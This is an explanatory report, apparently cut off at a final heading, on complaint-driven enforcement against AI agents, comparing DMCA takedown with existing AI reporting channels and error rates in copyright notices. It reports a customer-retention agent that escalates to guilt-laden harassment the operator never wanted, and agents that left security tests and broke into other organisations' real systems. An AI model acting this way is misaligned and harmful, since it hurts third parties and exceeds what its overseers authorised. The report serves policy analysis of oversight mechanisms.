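# User-report enforcement for AI agents and how it can fail

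## What is user-report enforcement?

User-report enforcement is a way of policing an online service in which action starts with an outside complaint. Someone reports a post, file or conduct that seems to break a law or rule, and the firm that runs the service decides what to do. For AI agents, this means that a firm suspends or restricts an agent because someone complained about it, rather than because the firm's own monitoring caught something. No law yet fully establishes such a system for agents. Similar systems have handled copyright, hate speech and other unlawful posts for years, and they are the best available evidence of how one for agents would operate.

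An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, buying things, running code or using websites, with little step-by-step human direction. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) compares ordinary language models to "copilots", which produce content on request, and agents to "autopilots", which take a goal such as conducting market research, plan the steps and carry them out with search engines, spreadsheets and other tools. This difference matters for complaints because an agent's bad action can affect a stranger who never chose to deal with it, whereas a chatbot's bad answer usually affects the person who asked the question.

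The *operator* is the person or firm that deploys an agent and sets its task. The *model provider* is the company that runs the AI model the agent calls, and it holds the logs of those calls. The *platform* is the service where the agent acts or is listed, such as a social network, a code host or a marketplace for agents. A *notice* is a report in which an outside party says that a particular item or agent breaks a law or rule and asks for action. Platforms and model providers are both intermediaries between the person complaining and the person whose conduct is at issue, and either might receive a notice.

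### The notice cycle in copyright law

The most fully developed template is section 512 of US copyright law, which Congress added in 1998 through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Copyright owners feared fast and cheap copying, and internet companies feared being liable for what their users uploaded. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)*, a briefing for Congress, describes the outcome as a "grand bargain". A firm that hosts users' files has no duty to look for infringement, but it must respond to proper notices to qualify for a *safe harbour*, which prevents copyright owners from collecting money damages from it for what its users stored there. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, a guide for the public, responding to a notice is always voluntary, and services do it to get this protection.

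For a hosted file the cycle has five steps:

1. The copyright owner, or someone acting for the owner, sends a notice to a contact whom the host has registered with the Copyright Office. (The statutory name for this contact is "designated agent", which has nothing to do with AI.)
2. The host removes the file or disables access to it "expeditiously". The statute gives no number of hours. The Copyright Office's view is that the time depends on the type and size of the service, and that large services should move faster than small ones.
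3. The host promptly tells the user who uploaded the file.
4. The user may send a *counter-notice*, a formal reply asking the host to restore the file because the removal was a mistake or hit the wrong material.
5. The host passes the counter-notice to the complainant and restores the file no sooner than 10 and no later than 14 business days after receiving it, unless the complainant first reports having gone to court.

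Title 17 of the U.S. Code specifies what a copyright takedown notice must contain. The complainant must sign it, identify the copyrighted work, identify the offending material with enough information for the host to find it, and give contact details. The complainant must also state that the notice is accurate, that they believe in good faith that the use is unauthorised, and, under penalty of perjury, that they have authority to act for the owner. A notice that falls well short of these requirements does not count as giving the host knowledge of infringement. But if it at least identifies the work and the material and gives contact details, the host has to make some effort to get a proper one.

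In a takedown notice, the complainant swears, under penalty of perjury, only to having authority to act for the owner. The claim that matters most to the user, that the file infringes, requires only an unsworn statement of good faith. A user who files a counter-notice must swear to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake, provide a name, address and telephone number, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. Anyone on either side who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that a file infringes, or that it was removed by mistake, owes damages and legal fees to those the lie injured. This penalty does not cover a careless complainant who sincerely believes the claim.

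Segura and Zhang (2024) modelled four ways of moderating content (central decisions by the platform, flagging, counter-notice and voting) and found that counter-notice led to the least over-removal, meaning the removal of more content than the rule requires. In practice, its effect depends on how many wronged users send a counter-notice.

A host that removes a file in good faith is not liable to the user for the removal, even if the file turns out to be lawful, as long as the host follows the counter-notice steps. To keep the safe harbour, a host must also have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances, so a series of complaints about single files can lead the host to close a user's whole account.

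### Why an intermediary leans towards removal

The classic account of the incentive comes from a defamation case, the Fourth Circuit's *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). In April 1995 someone posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts with offensive slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number for orders. Five days later Zeran was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He called AOL repeatedly while new postings kept appearing, and eventually he sued. The appeals court ruled for AOL under Section 230, a 1996 law that shields online services from liability for what their users post.

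Zeran had asked for an exception where the service already had notice. The court refused, because a service that can lose money by leaving a message up but not by taking one down has a "natural incentive simply to remove messages upon notification", whether or not they are defamatory. Lawyers call this the heckler's veto. *Section 230* (2025), a legal history of the statute, attributes the breadth of the early rulings to this fear that one user's unverified complaint could silence another. The ruling hurt people like Zeran, whose complaint was true on the facts the court accepted.

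Grimmelmann (2023), in *An Economic Model of Intermediary Liability*, written with the economist Pengfei Zhang, gives the problem a formal shape. The platform cannot see whether an item is harmful. It sees only a probability, and it can take the item down, leave it up, or pay to find out for certain. Leave out the paid investigation for a moment and the choice comes down to one inequality. Let $p$ be the probability that the notice is right, $L_\text{ignore}$ the cost to the intermediary of ignoring a valid notice, and $L_\text{remove}$ the cost to the intermediary of a wrongful removal. Removing is cheaper when

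$$p \times L_\text{ignore} > (1-p) \times L_\text{remove},$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{L_\text{remove}}{L_\text{remove} + L_\text{ignore}}.$$

In an invented example, ignoring a valid notice costs a host $10,000 on average, and wrongly removing a file costs it $100 in lost business. Obeying a notice is then cheaper on average whenever its chance of being valid is above 100 / 10,100, or about 1%. If a notice has a 5% chance of being valid, ignoring it costs 0.05 × $10,000 = $500 on average and obeying it costs 0.95 × $100 = $95, so the host obeys.

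If the host can also investigate, checking this notice is worthwhile only if it costs less than $95, which is what the host stands to lose by removing the file unread. With these figures, checking a notice is never worth more than about $99, however likely the notice is to be valid. An hour of a lawyer's time to decide whether a parody is lawful would cost more than that.

This calculation leaves out the uploader's loss. Suppose the file earns its uploader $5,000 and $10,000 is a fair measure of the copyright owner's loss from a real infringement. A host that had to count the uploader's loss as its own would face a threshold of 5,100 / 15,100, or about 34%. In this model, over-removal comes from the gap between 1% and 34%, which the good-faith immunity in section 512 helps to preserve.

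For copyright, $L_\text{ignore}$ can be estimated by multiplying statutory damages by the chance that the owner sues and wins. Those damages run from $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. The chance that the owner sues and wins has just fallen. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes how a jury awarded music companies $1 billion against the internet provider Cox, which kept serving subscribers after repeated notices about them. In March 2026 the Supreme Court threw out that result, holding that a provider is liable for contributing to users' infringement only if it induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. Knowing about the infringement is not enough. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the outcome but not the reasoning, warned that internet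 providers now have little reason to keep complying with the DMCA.

In the formula, a smaller $L_\text{ignore}$ raises the threshold for removal. If it dropped from $10,000 to $100 in the invented example, the host would remove only when a notice was more likely right than wrong. The lean towards removal therefore depends on the host's liability for ignoring a notice, and whoever writes a reporting law for agents will set that liability, deliberately or not. Most of the record on copyright takedown comes from years when hosts faced more liability for ignoring a notice than they do now.

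### When the target is an agent

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-retention agent whose operator has told it to reduce churn, the rate at which customers cancel. Messages that play on guilt reduce cancellations, and the agent escalates until it is harassing people, which the operator never wanted.

Suppose the operator sells subscriptions and the agent writes to 5,000 customers through a messaging platform. One woman who has cancelled gets fourteen messages in two days about how badly she has let the team down. She reports the sender to the platform and attaches the messages. The platform suspends the sending account and tells the operator, who may not have known about the problem. The operator replies that the agent was answering her questions, or that a bad instruction caused the problem and has been removed. If the platform copied the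 section 512 timetable, it would restore the account 10 to 14 business days after that reply, unless she went to court.

The DMCA cycle can be applied to the agent, but it fits badly. Only a copyright owner or someone acting for the owner can send a DMCA notice, so few people can legitimately complain about any one file. Any of the agent's 5,000 customers could complain about it, as could a competitor posing as one, and they would have no ownership to swear to. The waiting period also does more harm. A video that is offline for two weeks loses two weeks of views, while suspending the agent leaves 4,999 other customers without replies, some of them in the middle of getting a refund.

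A larger difference is in the evidence. A disputed video doesn't change after the complaint, so a reviewer can play it beside the original. The harassment is a past event, and examining the agent today may tell a reviewer little about it, because the operator can have changed the agent's instructions since, and language models often give different outputs to the same input. The remaining evidence is in records held by different parties, and the platform has the messages.

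Chocron and colleagues explain that the model provider has the input and output of each model call, with a time, a session and an account, and keeps them only for a limited period. It cannot see what the agent did in the outside world, which tools it used, or how the operator's software altered the text on its way to the model. The woman has the messages in her inbox, which identify neither the model provider nor the account behind the agent. Linking observed conduct to the responsible account or operator is called *attribution*. It can be the hardest part of the process for an agent, whereas the host of a file can often look up who uploaded it, and section 512 lets a copyright owner get a subpoena ordering the host to identify that person.

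Then there is the question of what to stop. Removing a file is one act with one obvious size. With the retention agent, an intermediary could:

- end the session, the single run of the agent that wrote to this woman, which leaves any other sessions free to write to other customers in the same way;
- suspend the account that the agent uses on the platform, which silences it there for all 5,000 customers;
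- shut down the deployment, meaning the agent as the operator configured it, on every platform where it runs;
- cut off the operator's access to the model, which also halts any unrelated agents the operator runs on it, such as one that sends out invoices.

Chocron and colleagues also list milder steps to take before suspension and termination: warning the operator and throttling the agent. They note that one operator runs many agents at once and that a single task can spawn several agents and sessions, so a narrow stop may miss most of the problem and a wide one may halt a lot of legitimate activity. Halting the invoicing agent would be a *wrongful stop*, the suspension or removal of an agent that broke no rule, even though the notice that led to it was entirely correct.

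The formula above has no term for this, because $p$ covers only whether the complaint is true. How broadly the stop applies does affect $L_\text{remove}$, by a different amount for each intermediary. Suppose, with invented figures, that a law made ignoring a valid notice about an agent cost any intermediary $10,000. A messaging platform that would lose $100 of business by suspending the account would act on a 1% chance that the complaint was right. A model provider that would lose $2,000 in fees by cutting off the operator would act at 2,000 / 12,000, or about 17%, which is still far below an even chance.

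## Where can people report an AI agent today?

Copyright takedown combines an outsider's notice, a legal reason for the host to act on it, a right of reply and a timetable. None of the channels described below for reporting AI agents has all four. Their recipients also have different powers. A model provider can cut off an agent that runs on its model, and a marketplace can hide an add-on that agents use. Other recipients only collect reports for developers to learn from and cannot stop an agent.

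| Channel | Who may report | Can the recipient stop an agent? | Deadlines | Reply by the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI company's own form | Users and the public | Yes, if the agent runs on that company's model | None stated | None described with the form |
| ClawHub, a marketplace for agent add-ons | Signed-in users | It can hide the add-on or ban the publisher | None stated | Rescan or appeal |
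| EU AI Act complaints tool | Any person or firm, by name | Only by enforcing the Act | None stated | None stated |
| EU AI Act whistleblower tool | People with a professional link to the company | Only by enforcing the Act | 7 and 14 working days, then 3 months | None stated |
| FLARE-AI, a shared form for AI flaws | Anyone | No, it passes reports on | None stated | None stated |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange, a draft industry scheme | Member organisations | No | 4 business days, then 30 and 90 days, all for the reporting member | The reporting member is often the target |

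### The AI companies' own forms

The woman who got fourteen messages from the retention agent might start with the company whose model wrote them, if she could find out which one it was. If it was Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the help page *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* lists several ways for users and the public to make a report. A reader can report a publicly shared Claude conversation with a button on it or through a separate form. Another form takes reports of any output that the reader thinks breaks Anthropic's usage policies or local law and "should be removed or restricted". People can also report safety problems by email.

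All the forms are for reporting content, but her complaint is about the agent's conduct. Each of the fourteen messages might be acceptable alone, and Anthropic cannot remove them from her inbox. When an agent buys the wrong goods or deletes someone's files, there is even less content to report. The safety mailbox looks like the closest fit, but Anthropic asks people who write to it for enough detail to replicate the issue. She can't provide that because she has never seen the instructions the operator gave the agent.

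The page sets no deadline for handling a report, describes no way for the person whose content was reported to reply, and does not commit Anthropic to any particular action. Suppose the model provider would lose $2,000 in fees by cutting off the operator, while ignoring her complaint would carry no legal penalty and cost perhaps $100 in bad publicity. The provider would come out ahead by acting only if it were about 95% sure she was right (2,000 / 2,100). Section 512 gives a host a reason to remove too much, whereas a provider in this position would tend to leave agents running. Real companies also act because their own policies require it, so 95% is probably too high, but the tendency to leave agents running seems likely to hold as long as no law penalizes ignoring a complaint about an agent.

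Anthropic's one rule against bad reporters lets it stop processing notices, after a warning, from people who frequently submit "manifestly unfounded" ones. Because the notices must be both frequent and manifestly unfounded, the rule would catch someone who sends fifty baseless complaints but miss a competitor who sends one plausible false complaint. The only request on the page that requires proof of standing is a website owner's request to block a particular web address from Claude's outputs. The owner must show a registration record, a payment receipt or something similar. Such proof works because domain ownership leaves records, while receiving a nasty message from an agent mostly doesn't.

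OpenAI has a phone line answered by an AI agent, and callers don't need a ChatGPT account. The agent can answer general questions, but it cannot submit a report, start an account review or guarantee a follow-up. If it directs callers to another reporting route, they must complete that one before OpenAI receives a report.

Some firms between the model provider and the operator also take reports. Botmaker supplies chatbots to businesses, and its *AI Event Report* describes an online form that people can use, anonymously if they wish, to report technical incidents, suspected bias, security weaknesses or general concerns about its AI systems. A vendor like this can more easily identify which business deployed a bot than the model provider can. But the person the bot messages would first need to know that the vendor exists, and a message sent in a shop's name rarely mentions it.

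### A marketplace where four reports were enough

Only one of these channels, ClawHub, has published a rule under which reports alone triggered removal. ClawHub is the public marketplace for *skills*, bundles of files that teach the AI agent OpenClaw to do a specific task. In early February 2026, according to OpenClaw's *ClawHub* (2026), the marketplace by default hid any skill that more than three different users had reported, without requiring a moderator to look at it first. Any signed-in user could report a skill, but had to give a reason and could have at most 20 active reports at once. Moderators could later restore or delete the skill, and abusing the report function could get an account banned.

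So four accounts could hide a skill, and by using all of their reports, they could keep 20 skills hidden at a time. To deter throwaway accounts, ClawHub required people publishing skills to have a GitHub account at least a week old, but people reporting skills only had to sign in.

A fixed count also works badly for popular skills when nobody is malicious. Suppose one user in a thousand reports a good skill by mistake, independently of the others, and no moderator clears the reports as they come in. A skill with 1,000 users gets one mistaken report on average and has about a 2% chance of reaching four. A skill with 10,000 users gets ten on average and has about a 99% chance of reaching four. ClawHub could have avoided this by raising the threshold with the number of users, but malicious skills would then stay up longer once they became popular, which is when they do the most damage.

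OpenClaw has since rewritten the rules. The version in place in late November 2026, *Moderation and Account Safety*, does not mention a number of reports that would hide a skill. It tells users to report only unsafe marketplace content, such as malicious listings, impersonation, suspicious install instructions or skills that don't declare the credentials they need. Complaints about security holes in a skill's code go to the publisher, and disputes over who owns a name go through a separate process. In OpenClaw's staff guide, a moderator hides the skill as part of resolving a report, which suggests that a person now makes the decision. It is unclear from the public rules whether the software still counts reports.

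ClawHub still automates some enforcement against a publisher's whole account. Every day it checks what it calls publisher abuse pressure signals. A publisher who crosses a threshold gets an automatic warning, and if the next scan after the warning's deadline gives the same result, ClawHub may act against the account without further review. Lower-confidence signals do not trigger this. The rules do not define the signals, so a publisher can't tell whether user reports affect them. According to the staff guide, a ban hides every skill the publisher owns and revokes the tokens that let the publisher's software connect to ClawHub. Reversing the ban restores the skills but not the tokens.

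ClawHub lets the target of a report respond. The May 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation* let owners request a new scan of a skill they thought ClawHub had wrongly held, and said they "may be able to" submit an appeal explaining what had changed or why the flag was incorrect. The November version adds an appeal form for people locked out by a ban and says moderators can lift a hold once they confirm a false positive. Neither version sets a deadline for ClawHub to answer, whereas a counter-notice under section 512 triggers one.

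Hiding a skill also does less than stopping an agent. The holds in the November rules affect public listing and installation, but the rules describe no way to remove the files from an agent already using them. Reporting a malicious skill on ClawHub therefore protects future users more than present ones. If the skill is innocent, the publisher loses new installs but existing users can keep using it, so wrongly hiding a skill probably does less harm than wrongly stopping a running agent.

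### Complaints to the European Union

The European Commission has set up two reporting channels to help enforce the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Reports from both go to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the Act's rules on general-purpose models. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, explains who can use each channel.

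Any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act can use the complaints tool. The complainant needs no connection to the company and, according to Latvijas Banka, need not have suffered any harm. A competitor could therefore complain openly instead of posing as a customer. Complaints can't be anonymous, which makes it harder for one person to complain under many identities but will also deter some people with true complaints against firms they depend on.

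The tool covers fewer agents than this suggests, because it takes complaints only about systems that the AI Office supervises directly. These are mainly of two kinds:

- systems built by the company that also made the underlying general-purpose model, or by another company in its group;
- systems integrated into a very large online platform or search engine, which under EU law means one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

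The tool would cover the retention agent if the company that made the model had also built the agent, but not if a subscription business had built it on another company's model and run it over ordinary email. The woman would get the same fourteen messages in both cases and could not tell from them which case was hers. She would also have to believe that the agent had infringed the AI Act. A botched purchase or a rude message would not be enough on its own.

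The AI Act whistleblower tool is for insiders. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it. They can stay anonymous and still exchange messages with the AI Office through a secure inbox. The AI Office confirms receipt within 7 working days, says within 14 working days whether it is competent to handle the case, and gives feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

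Those deadlines cover when the whistleblower must hear back, and none requires the AI Office to stop anything by a given day. They suit a slow investigation into how a company builds its systems, but would do little about an agent that is writing to customers now. When the tool opened in November 2025, EU law did not yet automatically protect people who reported breaches of the AI Act from retaliation by their employers. According to Pingen, the EU's Whistleblower Directive would cover them from 2 August 2026.

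An insider can also report what customers never see. An employee of the subscription business might know that managers had read the complaints about the retention agent and left it running because cancellations had fallen. An outsider could show what arrived in one inbox, but hardly ever what the managers knew or why they kept the agent running.

### FLARE-AI and the Shared AI Findings Exchange

Two newer projects collect reports so that developers can learn from them. FLARE-AI, released on 1 July 2026, is open-source software that lets anyone report a flaw or incident in any general-purpose AI system. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre developed it with 49 experts from 32 organisations, as they describe in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026). They consulted Anthropic and Google, the security body MITRE, the model-sharing site Hugging Face and the AI Incident Database, a public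 collection of reported failures.

The team first compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The systems collected different information, sorted harms into incompatible categories, and had different policies on anonymity and on what they could share. Even experienced researchers often did not know where to send a report, and many techniques for getting round a model's safety measures ended up on social media. A flaw in one company's model often exists in other companies' models, so a responsible researcher might want to tell a dozen organisations, which could take a day or more of filling in forms.

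FLARE-AI provides a single form for sending a report to many recipients. A few opening questions sort the report, and the form then shows only the questions that apply. Six fields are required, and reporters can fill in up to 30. The software produces a machine-readable file and preselects the developers, security bodies and databases that the flaw seems to affect. The form asks about child sexual abuse material in the first step and directs anyone reporting it to the proper authorities, because merely possessing such material can be a crime.

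At the demonstration stage, FLARE-AI delivers reports to only a few organisations that have agreed to receive them. To report to any other organisation, the reporter gets a list of suitable recipients and a file to download and send themselves. Organisations that receive a report are not obliged to act on it.

Such an open form works partly because recipients don't have to act on reports. A mistaken report takes each recipient some time to read, so FLARE-AI can accept reports from anyone and ask for only six fields. The same design would be dangerous if each recipient could stop agents and felt pressed to do so. If a false report reached twelve companies that could each halt the agent, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly doing so, the chance that at least one would halt it is about 46%. Sending one report to many recipients is a good way to spread a warning, but a false report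 is more likely to stop an agent when more of them can act on it.

FLARE-AI also suits researchers better than victims. Its reports describe flaws in models and can be complete without naming any operator. The woman with fourteen messages could describe the pattern, and a developer might learn that its model uses guilt when told to reduce cancellations. That could help customers of other businesses, but it would not stop the agent that is writing to her.

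The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is an August 2026 draft proposal from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations that includes Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. It follows several incidents in which agents left controlled security tests and got into other organisations' real systems. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would include companies that deploy models, AI developers, cloud and tool providers, operators of critical infrastructure and independent researchers. Government agencies could watch but would have no control.

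A member would have to report when an AI system gets into someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised. Members would also report certain near misses. They would tell affected organisations as soon as possible, file a confidential first report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and give an update on repairs within 90 days. All of these deadlines apply to the member making the report. SAFE would look for recurring failures and recommend security measures.

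SAFE is a scheme for companies to report their own agents' cyber incidents. This makes it close to the reverse of copyright takedown, where the deadlines bind the firm that receives the complaint. Members of the public have no role unless they count as independent researchers. The retention agent's conduct would not qualify either, since it did not break into any system or leak anything.

The draft does address the loss of evidence that weakens outside complaints. Members would have to keep the prompts, a record of the agent's steps, its tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the draft is modeled on NASA's aviation safety reporting system, and compared the *harness*, the software that runs an agent and connects it to its tools, to an aircraft's flight recorder. Because the harness passes on each action the agent takes,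 it holds information that a model provider's logs lack. Under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a company could not withhold a report on the grounds that its agent had mistaken a real system for a simulated one.

SAFE has no formal safe harbour, so a member would be describing its own agent's misconduct in detail with no promise about how others might use the account. By contrast, the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report unintentional violations to NASA's system. SAFE is counting on security teams' existing habit of sharing information about threats. Nvidia's deputy security chief, Julien Soriano, says there has been "very little pushback", but that was at the draft stage, before any member had reported anything that could be used against it in a lawsuit.

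### Hotlines for agents

AI agents can also report suspected misbehaviour by other agents through two new hotlines, according to Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (16 September 2026). The hotlines followed a series of incidents involving agents.

By June 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had already published the address of a personal hotline for AIs and asked humans not to use it. Greenblatt also publishes encryption keys and tells senders to distrust any that do not match the copies posted elsewhere. The keys let an agent check that only Greenblatt will receive its message, but they don't show Greenblatt who sent it. A human could pose as an agent, and an agent could be following an operator's orders to make trouble for a rival.

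Agents could still be useful witnesses. When several agents work on one task, another agent may be the only one to see what went wrong, and it may have the messages they exchanged. An outside researcher who receives an agent's report can publish it or warn the company concerned, but cannot suspend an account at a model provider. The report stops an agent only if someone at the model provider, the platform or the operator believes it and acts on it.

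## How often are copyright notices wrong?

The channels for reporting AI agents are too new to have a public record of how many reports were true. Copyright takedown has such a record because a few companies, mainly Google, send copies of the notices they receive to a public archive called Lumen. Researchers can open the page named in a notice and judge whether the complaint is valid.

A copyright notice can identify the wrong file, or it can make an unsound claim, for example because the file is a parody or someone else owns the work. Most of the research counts these errors. A service can also respond to a correct notice by removing more than the sender named, and counts of bad notices don't include those wrong removals.

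### A hand check of 1,826 requests

Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen online services and notice senders for one of the three studies in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*. Most of the services received few notices and had people read them. Some of the larger ones received hundreds of thousands or millions a year, mostly sent by software, and no longer had people check the vast majority.

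For the other two studies, the team read notices. They collected all 288,675 notices in Lumen from May to October 2013, which contained 108,331,663 requests, each typically about one web address. Google's web search received 99.8% of the requests. The team drew 1,826 requests at random and, with law students, compared what each sender claimed to own with what the sender wanted removed.

Agents, mainly enforcement firms and trade associations, sent 92% of the sampled requests, mostly for the music, film and pornography industries. About 95% came through a Google programme for bulk senders with a record of accuracy. More than two thirds targeted torrent and file-search sites, where pirated copies are common.

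Even so, Urban and colleagues judged 28.4% of the requests questionable. In 4.2%, the target plainly did not match the work. A notice about the singer Usher targeted the film *The House of Usher*, and one about HBO's series *Girls* targeted an episode of *New Girl*. Another request targeted the 397th page of results for a search on Microsoft software, which listed no Microsoft products. A further 15.4% did not properly meet the legal requirements for a notice, nearly always because the sender had not identified the work or the infringing copy clearly enough. Often the address led to a page that listed many works. Another 7.3% involved possible fair use, the US doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying, and 2.3% raised something other than copyright. Some requests had more than one problem. *Takedown in two worlds* (Urban, Schofield and Karaganis, 2017), a later peer-reviewed version, put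 the questionable share at 31%.

Lumen's copies of notices show what a sender asked for but not whether the platform complied, as Search Engine Journal points out. Google reports that it acted on 97.5% of requests. Even if the 2.5% it refused were all among the 28.4% that were questionable, it would still have granted the other 25.9 points, or 91% of the questionable requests. In TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"*, Karaganis said that Google "probably over removes content" and that some other services grant every request.

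The case is much weaker for the plain mismatches. By the same reasoning, Google honoured at least 1.7 of the 4.2 points, or 40%. But Urban and colleagues also cite Daniel Seng's finding that Google acted on only 96.2% of requests from its trusted bulk senders, and at that rate the minimum falls to 0.4 points, about a tenth of the mismatches. So Google may have refused most of the plain mismatches, even though it certainly obeyed most of the doubtful requests.

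### What the critics got right

Defenders of copyright owners sharply criticised the 28.4% figure. Madigan and Hartline (2016), in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Notice and Takedown Debate*, called the report "a policy piece masquerading as an independent study". Their best point is that a questionable notice can still be valid. The largest group in the 28.4% consists of requests that identified something badly, and such requests can still concern real infringement. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection From Small Copyright Owners* adds that many of the supposed fair uses were remixes and cover versions, which often need a licence. Urban and colleagues agree that they did not do a full fair use analysis on any request.

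Without those two groups, errors make up at most 6.5% of the sample, counting both mismatches and complaints about something other than copyright. Madigan and Hartline argue that the true rate is lower, because some apparent mismatches may be pages that changed after the notice. But the coding rules may have hidden some errors. In 26% of cases the page had gone before the reviewers reached it, and they counted those requests as valid unless something else was wrong. If they could spot a mismatch only in the remaining 74%, the mismatch rate among those requests was about 5.7%. A fair reading of the sample is that around one request in twenty was plainly wrong and that more than one in four needed a person to look at it.

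Both critics also argue that Google would not have granted 97% of requests if nearly 30% were bad. This doesn't follow, because Google's search engine removes the address it receives and can grant a request without finding the infringing item. Google also loses almost nothing by removing a link, since the page's owner is usually not its customer, so it has little reason to refuse a doubtful request.

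Nova's critic makes two mistaken statistical complaints. The first is that the estimate of mismatches "could be off by as much as 7 million". Urban and colleagues estimated 4.5 million mismatched requests across the whole archive, and 7 million was the top of their range, which started at 2 million. Even that range is too wide, because they used the margin of error for a share near one half. For a share of 4.2% in a sample of 1,826, the usual formula gives about 0.9 percentage points either way, or roughly 3.6 to 5.5 million mismatched requests. The second complaint is that the random draw for the team's smaller sample must have gone wrong, because one person had sent over half of the requests in it. But she had sent nearly a million requests to Google's services in six months, so a second draw would very probably have included her too.

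The study's preface discloses that Google helped fund it, so suspicion is reasonable. Urban and colleagues say that no funder saw the results before publication. They also resolved doubtful cases in favour of the sender, which worked against the conclusion Google would have liked.

The objection about scope is harder to answer. Nearly every request went to one company's search engine, which doesn't host the pages and has no uploader to notify. Urban and colleagues warn against extending the numbers to other services, so evidence about those services has to come from elsewhere.

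### Notices that researchers knew to be false

Some researchers have sent bad notices on purpose. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) lists several such experiments, all of them old and now mainly of historical interest. In 2004 the Dutch group Bits of Freedom opened accounts with ten internet providers and posted a famous nineteenth-century political essay, long out of copyright. It then complained to each provider under a different identity. Seven of the ten removed the essay.

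Researchers at Oxford did the same with a passage on press freedom from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. A British provider removed it without question. An American one told the complainant to supply the statements the DMCA requires, including one under penalty of perjury. In India, Rishabh Dara (2011) sent various services increasingly unreasonable demands, and they still removed a good deal of material, including some the demands hadn't targeted.

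With ten providers, seven removals could come from a true removal rate anywhere between about 35% and 93%. But in these experiments, unlike in the Lumen sample, the researchers knew every notice was false, so the results show that providers can comply at a high rate even when no notice is valid.

The American provider's reply suggests that requiring sworn statements can at least slow down a false complainant, but it does little to improve the quality of the claim. Complainants must include the required statements in Google's web form, and Urban and colleagues found almost no notices without them. Yet problems in identifying the works were more common in 2013 than in an earlier study of notices from 2002 to 2005. With a form for reporting agents, complainants would probably also fill in every box without describing what the agent did any better.

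### Open forms draw the wrong complaints

The second manual check covered Google Image Search, which received only about 33,000 requests in the six months. Individuals and small businesses sent most of them, without agents or much automation, and many targeted social media posts, personal websites and blogs. Urban and colleagues found 70.2% of a sample of 1,732 requests questionable.

One woman in Sweden, whom the team calls Ella Miller, sent 52.9% of the sample. Her requests mostly pointed to forum threads and blog posts that she considered defamatory or threatening, and none were copyright complaints. The table compares the remaining requests with those to web search. The categories overlap, and a dash means the team gave no separate figure.

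| Problem with the request | Web search | Image search, without Miller |
|---|---|---|
| At least one problem | 28.4% | 36.8% |
| Target does not match the work | 4.2% | – |
| Work or copy badly identified, or other formal defect | 15.4% | 2.9% |
| Possible fair use | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| Not really a copyright complaint | 2.3% | 15.1% |
| Doubtful ownership | – | 6.1% |
| Work probably out of copyright | – | 1.0% |

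The professionals' software mostly erred by misidentifying the item. The individuals usually knew which page they wanted removed, but copyright was often the wrong ground for removing it. Over a third of the misdirected complaints in the right-hand column were about privacy, typically from people who appeared in a photograph.

Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren studied requests to Google about 9,890 addresses on Israeli websites. According to the Stanford list, 66% had nothing to do with copyright, mostly because of one abusive sender trying to protect its reputation. Of the real copyright requests, at least 88% identified clear infringement and 5% were probably mistaken. Shapeways, a 3D-printing marketplace, received just under 1,000 notices in a year. Its representative, Michael Weinberg, said that people used the copyright process for unrelated complaints and that the quality of notices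 did not depend on the size of the sender (Tushnet 2016).

Complaints about agents would come largely from individuals, so the image-search figures are probably a better guide than those for web search. Miller used a copyright form to complain about abuse, and the woman who received fourteen messages from the retention agent would be doing much the same if she reported the agent's conduct on a form meant for illegal content. A channel that accepted complaints about any harm would receive fewer misdirected reports, but its reviewers would also have to judge claims about privacy, fraud and harassment, which are harder to check than whether two files match.

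YouTube gives the clearest comparison of open and restricted reporting because it runs both. Anyone can use its web form, but only vetted partners can use Content ID, which compares uploads with reference files supplied by rights holders. YouTube counted just over 9,000 of these partners in late 2021. In 2025 its reviewers judged more than 6% of removal requests through the web form to be likely false claims of ownership, a rate more than ten times that of its other removal tools. That figure excludes ordinary mistakes. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals* gives the form's full results for 2021, when YouTube classed 8.6% of requests as abusive and another 6.5% as invalid, so about 15% failed.

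Vetting may not explain the whole gap between the tools. Google's *Transparency Report*, which covers YouTube, defines abuse as something its review team finds in a web form submission, and reviewers may look less closely at requests from partners they already trust. Mistakes in the restricted tool also do more damage, because a single bad reference file can affect thousands of videos, as YouTube explains in TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. Content ID can also match a recording perfectly and still produce a wrongful claim if the recording is out of copyright or the claimant never owned it. According to TorrentFreak, over 65% of uploaders' disputes in 2024 ended in their favour.

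### Five billion requests in a year

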